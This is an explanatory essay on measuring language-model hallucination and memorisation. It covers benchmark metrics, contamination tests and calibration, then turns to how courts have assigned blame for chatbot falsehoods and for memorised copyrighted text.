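In the late-2026 results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 9%. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, which here is about 12/21, or 57%. The same results can therefore support the claim that the model hallucinates on about one question in eight or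 the claim that it hallucinates more than half the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, so they must answer no more than about 4% of all questions incorrectly, a third of Fable's share. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third with 8%. A model can have a rate this low while knowing very little. If it got 5 questions in 100 right, got 8 wrong and declined 87, its rate would be 8/95, or about 8%.

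The best model again depends on the penalty. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 would lower Fable's score from 67 to about 43. A hypothetical model with 50 right answers, 2 wrong answers and 48 abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 4%. It would score 48 with a penalty of 1, well below Fable, and 44 with a penalty of 3, narrowly above Fable.

This kind of hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its errors would stay at 12 but the denominator would fall from 21 to 20, so its rate would rise from 57% to 60%. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the extra correct answers would slightly lower Fable's score on the index.

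Models have improved a great deal on this kind of test. When the benchmark first appeared, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Scores from the original and new versions aren't directly comparable, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Developers' own figures need more care. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the highest score the model reached at any effort setting, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's technical documentation didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. If a company took its best accuracy from one setting and its lowest error rate from another, no version people could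 use would match both.

### Finding test questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from task contamination, in which the model was trained on the same kind of question. A model trained on three school mathematics problems may have to reason to solve a fourth, but one trained on 10,000 may solve a new problem from familiar patterns.

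Researchers can look for contamination directly when developers publish their training data, as the makers of Olmo 3 do. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers' usual filters, which mostly look for matching text, together removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

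Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy didn't rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but these were a poor check because Olmo 3 was close to chance on them from the start. The researchers call this "shallow generalization".

The gain on the second half counts as generalisation, because the fine-tuning data did not include those questions. But the gain would mislead someone who uses a reasoning test to predict how a model will handle other reasoning tasks. So even evaluators who know what is in the training data still have to decide how different a new case must be before success on it counts as generalisation.

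When the training data are secret, evaluators must rely on indirect signs of contamination. If they can see token probabilities, they can use CoDeC, a method described in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), to compare the model's confidence on each test item with and without extra examples in the prompt. The examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar items but lower it on memorised ones, apparently by disrupting recall. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

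Evaluators who can see only a model's answers can hide one wrong option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to work out from the question, so a match suggests memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three reproduced far fewer options from newly written questions than from existing benchmarks. They still reproduced some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a match isn't conclusive.

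Artificial Analysis keeps some AA-Omniscience questions private for comparison. When the current version came out in October 2026, average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions, so the two sets were about equally hard at the start. If future models do much better on the public questions, leakage will be a likely explanation.

### Rewording a question and changing its numbers

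Evaluators can also alter a test question and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, give an example with three versions:

- **Original.** Jack's stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch. The average book has 160 pages.
- **Reworded.** Maria has a pile of 6 "tomes" with the same measurements. The answer is still 160.
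- **New numbers.** Emily's 5 notebooks make a stack 15 inches high, and 90 pages make an inch. The answer is now 270.

A model that had stored only the original answer would fail on the third version. But when models could write out their reasoning, they did about as well with new numbers as with the old ones. A model that can solve a problem step by step doesn't need to remember the answer, so a normal test can't show whether it has memorised it.

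Lan and colleagues therefore made two models answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. They used questions from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, which the models' developers had reported using. For comparison they used GSM1K, which came out after both models' training data had been collected. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
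|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3 | Not reported | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0 | Not reported | 18.3 |

Changing the numbers in the questions lowered accuracy on those from the training data but made little difference on GSM1K. The models had apparently learned a shortcut from the meaning of a question to its answer that mostly still worked when the question was reworded. Passing a rewording test is therefore weak evidence of generalisation. The models kept more than half their accuracy with new numbers, so contamination doesn't mean that every correct answer came from memory.

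Lan and colleagues convert the gap between the original and altered questions into a "contamination confidence". If p is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large without contamination, then for small p

B = 1/(−e · p · ln p) and confidence = B/(B + 1)

B is the upper limit on how strongly the result could favour contamination over no contamination, and the formula assumes the two were equally likely beforehand. A p of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and a p of 0.001 gives 0.98. This confidence mainly measures the strength of the evidence, although the researchers also present it as a measure of severity. With enough questions, even a small gap would give a confidence near 1.

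Failing a reworded question is also hard to interpret. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out the usual logic, which is that a model that reasons should cope with a paraphrase and one that relies on memory may not. But there are other possible explanations:

- The new wording may be harder to understand or may accidentally change the problem. "Tomes whose combined spine thickness measures 12 inches" is a less natural phrase than "a stack of books".
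- The model may be sensitive to wording in general. Ruscio and Thompson found facts that models could recall with one prompt format but not with another.
- The model may have learned a general method but use it only when a question looks familiar.

Rewording questions that the model can't have seen can help separate these explanations. If accuracy falls as much on those as on reworded questions from its training data, the fall isn't evidence of memorisation. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) has suitable materials for this comparison. Its models were deliberately trained on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions but not on the other 659, and it includes a paraphrased version of the test set.

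### What a believer in one process would measure

Someone who thinks the three labels don't correspond to anything in the model could stop counting hallucinations and measure calibration instead, by having the model give a probability with each answer and comparing those probabilities with how often it is right. Some benchmarks already collect this data. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, has models give a confidence score with every answer, but Artificial Analysis reports only their accuracy on it.

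Calibration alone isn't enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was wrong every time would have no calibration error if it always stated 0% confidence. Calibration averaged over all questions can also hide large errors on particular kinds of question. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 capitals and 100 obscure birthdays, always with 50% confidence. If it gets every capital right and every birthday wrong, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is off by 50 percentage points on both kinds of question.

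Anyone who believes there is one process should therefore report error and calibration separately for different types of question. The types could depend on how often the training data mention the answer, whether a rule determines it, and whether the prompt contains it. Unlike the labels, these types can help people decide how far to trust an answer before they check it. People often know beforehand that a question concerns an obscure birthday, but they can call the answer a hallucination only after checking it.

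Evaluators still need outside records. To check calibration, they need the correct answers, and to count how often a fact appears, they need the training data or a substitute such as visits to Wikipedia pages. The results for new numbers also show that accuracy can differ between questions a model has seen and similar ones it hasn't. An evaluator who reports those two groups separately still distinguishes memorised from generalised success, even if they use different labels.

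### Do different remedies need different labels?

Retrieval, abstention training and deduplication (removing repeated text from the training data) address different problems. Retrieval can supply a birthday that the model never learned, but it doesn't stop the model from reciting a memorised passage. Deduplication makes recitation less likely, because models reproduce passages more often when the training data repeat them.

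But repetition can also reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The singleton bound allows fewer errors when a model is miscalibrated, so they deliberately miscalibrated their models through repetition, which moved probability towards facts the models had learned well. They tested eight settings, all with models fine-tuned on biographies, and the reduction was clear in six.

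A developer who removes every duplicate from the training data to prevent recitation may lose a way of reducing false answers, which is a good practical reason to measure recitation and hallucination separately. This trade-off isn't evidence of separate mechanisms, because changing how often a text appears could increase one and reduce the other even if both depended on the same stored associations.

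Abstention training changes which questions a model answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward based on checking its output against retrieved documents. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 18 right and 27 wrong, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy on attempted questions rose because the model had learned to decline many it would have got wrong, not because training had added knowledge.

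The same remedy doesn't work for every false answer, as Cheang and colleagues found with wrong associations about familiar people. Retrieval can itself cause a new error if it returns a misleading document. "Hallucination" is therefore too broad a label for choosing a remedy. A developer needs to know whether the model never learned the fact, learned it but failed to recall it, or copied an error from its sources.

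## How the labels change who is blamed

When a chatbot's false answer harms someone, people ask who is responsible. Being responsible can mean helping to cause the harm, being answerable for it (owing other people an explanation, and perhaps an apology), or being legally liable (a court can order you to pay or to stop). One of these can apply without the others. A storm causes damage but can't answer for it, and an employer may be liable for an employee's careless driving without having been careless.

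A language model can cause harm, but it has no money or legal standing, and its apologies don't commit anyone to anything. The candidates for blame are therefore the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product, and the user who relied on its answer. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### An invented conviction

Suppose a ticket agency adds a chatbot built on another company's model to its website. A festival organiser asks about the organist Odile Varnham, and the chatbot answers that a court convicted her in 2019 of stealing from a church's organ fund. There was no such case. The organiser cancels her concert and tells two other festivals why.

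The developer might use the one-process view as an excuse, arguing that the model only computed probabilities and drew tokens, as it does for every question. Varnham's lawyer could reply that if the model produces every answer this way, the developer must have known before release that some answers would be false accusations.

The excuse that nothing malfunctioned rules out only one kind of fault, so someone may still be to blame. American product law, as the American Law Institute summarised it in 1998, distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from defective designs and inadequate warnings. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect. A car whose fuel tank bursts in every rear collision has a defective design, even if it was built as intended. Courts haven't settled how far product law covers chatbots, but the distinction also holds outside the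 law.

The lawyer's argument is better, though it is incomplete. Imagine that the developer's tests find an invented crime in 1 of every 100,000 answers about named people, and that users ask 10 million such questions a month. The developer can then expect about 100 invented crimes a month, even if it has no idea that Varnham will be one of the victims. But negligence also requires a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution and

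B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. If an invented crime does $5,000 of harm on average, the expected loss is $500,000 a month. A check that prevented 80% of these errors would save $400,000, so at a cost of $100,000 the developer should have used it. If the check also blocked a million accurate answers, its true burden would be much higher, and leaving it out might be reasonable.

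How the network works affects which precautions are possible. If the strong one-process view is right, nothing in the network differs between true and invented accusations, so the developer could foresee the errors but couldn't use the model's activity to screen them out. That would help the claimant argue that the harm was foreseeable, and help the developer argue that it was hard to prevent.

The experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names suggest that the developer could have trained the model to decline to answer questions about someone as obscure as Varnham. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors do much worse on false answers based on real associations, so the same would probably have been true if the model had instead confused a famous organist with a convicted colleague.

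The agency could have limited the chatbot to dates and prices, or blocked any criminal allegation that came without a source. Neither step required any knowledge of the network. The organiser could have looked for a news report or phoned Varnham. Repeating the accusation to two other festivals was a separate act, and defamation law generally holds people responsible for repeating a false accusation.

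I would be odd to conclude that one of the three must carry all the blame.

Each of them could have prevented the harm with modest effort, and the agency and the organiser could have done so without knowing anything about circuits.

### Does the word "hallucination" move the blame?

Susanne Förster and Yarden Skop argue that the word "hallucination" humanises the product and deflects responsibility from the company that sells it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to humanising language in general. They argue that AI can't "make up" facts and doesn't make "mistakes", and that such descriptions risk hiding the limits of what they call probabilistic automation systems.

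As early as 1995, Helen Nissenbaum wrote that a blamed computer stands in for "the one who is, or should be, accountable", a passage quoted in Untangled's *AI isn't hallucinating. We are*. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* finds that some legislative texts describe tools as "making" consequential decisions. This wording makes it easier to forget that a company chose to use the tool.

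Another drawback of "hallucination" is that we don't usually blame people for hallucinating, because they are ill, drugged or exhausted, but we do blame them for guessing when they should have checked. If a newspaper reports that the ticket agency's chatbot hallucinated, the word suggests an affliction, when the cause may have been a decision to release a product that guesses.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), whose abstract Language Log reproduces, call this kind of ambiguity "strategic polysemy". A term such as "hallucination" has a narrow technical definition and a broad human association, and speakers can benefit from both. A company could use the human association in its publicity and cite the technical definition when someone objects.

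Plain mechanical language can deflect blame just as well, by leaving out the company responsible for the model. At a hearing before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted that a chatbot might reproduce memorised text. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded this can't be completely ruled out with statistical systems, but said that the model "constructs text probabilistically" and doesn't retrieve stored passages.

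Writers can bring the company back into view by making it the subject of the sentence. The radio host Mark Walters, who sued over a false accusation by ChatGPT, writes in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that OpenAI "published false and defamatory statements" about him. Whether OpenAI did so in the legal sense was in dispute, but Walters was clearly accusing the company rather than the software. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, makes a smaller change for the same reason, and now says "AI products" instead of "AI tools".

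Defenders of the word "hallucination" reply to its critics that a familiar word warns people. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz told a court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent legal cases. A lawyer who had heard for months that chatbots hallucinate would have had less excuse for not knowing this, and would probably have trusted the output less. "Factually incorrect output" may be more accurate, but few people would remember it.

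This is a good reason to keep the word, but a warning also shifts responsibility to users, because the company can then say that they should have checked. Untangled connects this to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which people with little control over an automated system are blamed for what it does. A warning is fair to a festival organiser who can check a claim in five minutes, but less fair to someone who bought the product because they couldn't check claims themselves.

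The warning protects Varnham even less, who never saw it and never used the chatbot. It protects her only if the people who read the accusation take the warning seriously.

To test whether the word changes whom people blame, researchers could give two groups the same story, with "hallucinated" in one version and "stated something false" in the other, and ask who should compensate the victim. Without results from such an experiment, the claim that the word deflects blame is plausible, but the size of any effect is unknown.

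### False statements in court

The best-known defamation case over a chatbot began in May 2023, when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary included accusations of fraud and embezzlement against Walters, who had nothing to do with the real lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusations were false, and he never published them.

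On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. Cason relied partly on warnings, and MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate.
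- **Fault.** Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had also argued that he was a nationally known public figure. Under American law, such a person must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- **Damages.** Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover money.

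Cason rejected the simplest form of the foreseeability argument, that a developer is automatically liable for everything its model hallucinates, as Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Goldman also reads the decision as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination can't have acted with actual malice. That seems too generous as a rule, since a company could take some steps and still ignore a complaint about a particular accusation. Such a complaint brings the company close to knowing that the accusation is false, which is more than knowing that its model sometimes errs.

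Varnham would have a stronger case than Walters. The organiser believed the accusation, acted on it and passed it on, so Varnham could prove a loss. She would also have a good argument that she is a private person, and private people usually have to show only negligence. *Walters* is also the decision of one trial court in one state, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned the deployer of a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and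 fees.

Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Critics of humanising language fear exactly this kind of deflection. The tribunal called the argument a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to doubt one part of the site more than another.

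The tribunal also noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model. The tribunal could still decide the case because it needed to know only what the chatbot told Moffatt, whether that was accurate, and whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

Courts have been strictest with professional users. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz and a colleague submitted a brief that cited judicial decisions ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He gave particular weight to their standing by the cases after the court had questioned them.

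The High Court in London took a similar view in June 2025. In one of the two cases before it, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. He was still responsible for the false citations, because he had a duty to check them regardless of their source.

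The outcome in these cases never depended on whether the software produced its false statements differently from its true ones. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has the same duty to the court whether the model made up the name, garbled a real one or reproduced it from an unreliable website.

### Is a memorised song in the weights?

In copyright disputes, the finished model may itself be an unlawful copy. If it is, a company could infringe copyright by possessing or distributing the weights, even if no user asks for the copied text.

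Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the copyright-law sense. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. They distinguish memorisation from extraction, in which a user deliberately makes the model produce the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces it whatever the user intended.

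Their distinctions also help to divide responsibility. How much a model memorises depends on choices the developer made in training. Whether it regurgitates the memorised text depends on the design of the whole system, such as whether the deployer filters out long matches with known works. A user can deliberately extract the text but isn't responsible for the model having memorised it.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court accepted much of this picture in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court held that both memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users were acts of reproduction. An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not this memorisation. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT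 output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports that OpenAI also couldn't shift liability to users who typed simple prompts.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided the opposite about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photograph agency Getty Images had withdrawn its main claims about copying during training, leaving the question of whether the model was itself an "infringing copy". Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so model weights could in principle qualify. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain a reproduction of the work, and that Stable Diffusion didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement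 claims*, she said it wasn't enough that someone made copies of the photographs at the same time as the model.

The two courts disagree less than their rulings suggest. The Munich judges had outputs that matched particular lyrics, whereas the model in the London case, on the facts before the judge, stored none of the works. The London judge could have accepted Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition and still ruled for Stability AI, because they say explicitly that not all learning is memorisation.

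Getty did win a small part of its case. Stable Diffusion had generated some new images with Getty's watermark, and the judge found that this infringed Getty's trade marks in limited circumstances. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* notes that she held Stability AI responsible, not the users who wrote the prompts, because the company controlled the training data. Two of the report's labels apply to each of these images, because the model reproduced an existing watermark in a new picture.

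Both rulings could change on appeal. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* says the Munich judgment against OpenAI is under appeal. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Smith let Getty appeal her London ruling on the model, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* puts the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

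### Can probabilities be a copy?

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*, Suno argued that its model contained no training data, only mathematically learnt patterns and generalised features. This argument is close to the one-process view, because if everything in the weights is a learnt pattern, there seems to be no separate category of stored songs.

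The court's reasoning, summarised by Conventus Law, worked by elimination:

1. The model's output reproduced the melody of a protected song.
2. The match was not a matter of chance.
3. The user had not steered the model towards the melody with suggestive prompts. Repeating an identical prompt didn't count as steering, because the input and the resulting probabilities stayed the same.
4. The music could therefore have come only from the model.

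The court needed only one matching output per song. It then held that fixing a work in probability values is reproduction "in any form", a phrase from the EU's copyright directive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is safer when the match is longer. A few notes or a stock phrase could easily match by accident, but Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen passages suggests that a whole verse is unlikely to.

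The final step is correct as a claim about information. A model that gives each of the next 100 tokens of a lyric a probability of 0.999 will reproduce all 100 about 90% of the time, even though it generates each one probabilistically. A pattern can be specific enough to contain a work, just as an MP3 file contains a recording without containing anything that looks like sound. Google's lawyer and Suno, however, both treated patterns and stored works as alternatives.

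Critics think the court has stretched the idea of a copy. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the earlier Munich judgment mistakes training for copying. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises lawyers for treating training as a single act when it has at least five stages. Developers clearly make ordinary copies in the first stage, when they collect and clean the texts, but whether the trained model contains copies is a separate question. This is a fair point about where to look for copies, though it doesn't show that the last stage has none.

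An MP3 file also plays the same song every time, whereas a model may produce a memorised text only once in a thousand attempts. American courts haven't yet decided whether such a model is a copy, although *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper, counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. The paper predicts that under current law, courts will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, and Cooper consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy.

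The choice of test could matter a great deal. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only a small part was likely to appear even within 100,000 attempts. A judge might find a copy of most of the book if the test is whether the weights hold information about the text, but would find much less if the test is whether extraction is straightforward, since few people would call 100,000 attempts straightforward.

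### When the route to an answer matters

| Legal question | What a court needs to find out | Does it depend on what happens inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone publish a false accusation? | What the output meant to its readers, and whether it was true | No |
| Did the developer take reasonable care? | Which precautions it could have taken, and their cost | Partly, because some precautions rely on internal signals |
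| Should the user have checked? | The user's duties, the warnings and how easy it was to check | No |
| Do the weights contain a copy of a work? | Whether someone can recover the work from them | Yes, though the evidence is usually an output |
| Did the chatbot copy a web page? | What the system retrieved and reproduced | No, it depends on the system around the network |

On the Munich court's reasoning, a model's weights would contain a copy of a song that can be recovered from them, even if the model has no separate circuit for memorised text and uses the same weights to write new songs. Experiments that separate recitation from reasoning might help a developer remove the song, but a court could decide without them that the weights contain a copy.

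The case in which Google's lawyer was speaking concerns the last row. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had reproduced its news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), which advises the Court of Justice of the European Union but doesn't bind it, Szpunar treated the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on these articles. On retrieval, however, he advised that a chatbot that fetches and reuses online articles in real time may, in some circumstances, infringe publishers' rights, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

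A chatbot could print the same paragraph of a news article because the paragraph is stored in its weights, because it has just fetched the page, or because the user pasted the paragraph into the prompt. The sampling loop is identical in all three cases, but the publisher would have a complaint about the model in the first, about the search system in the second, and perhaps only about the user in the third.
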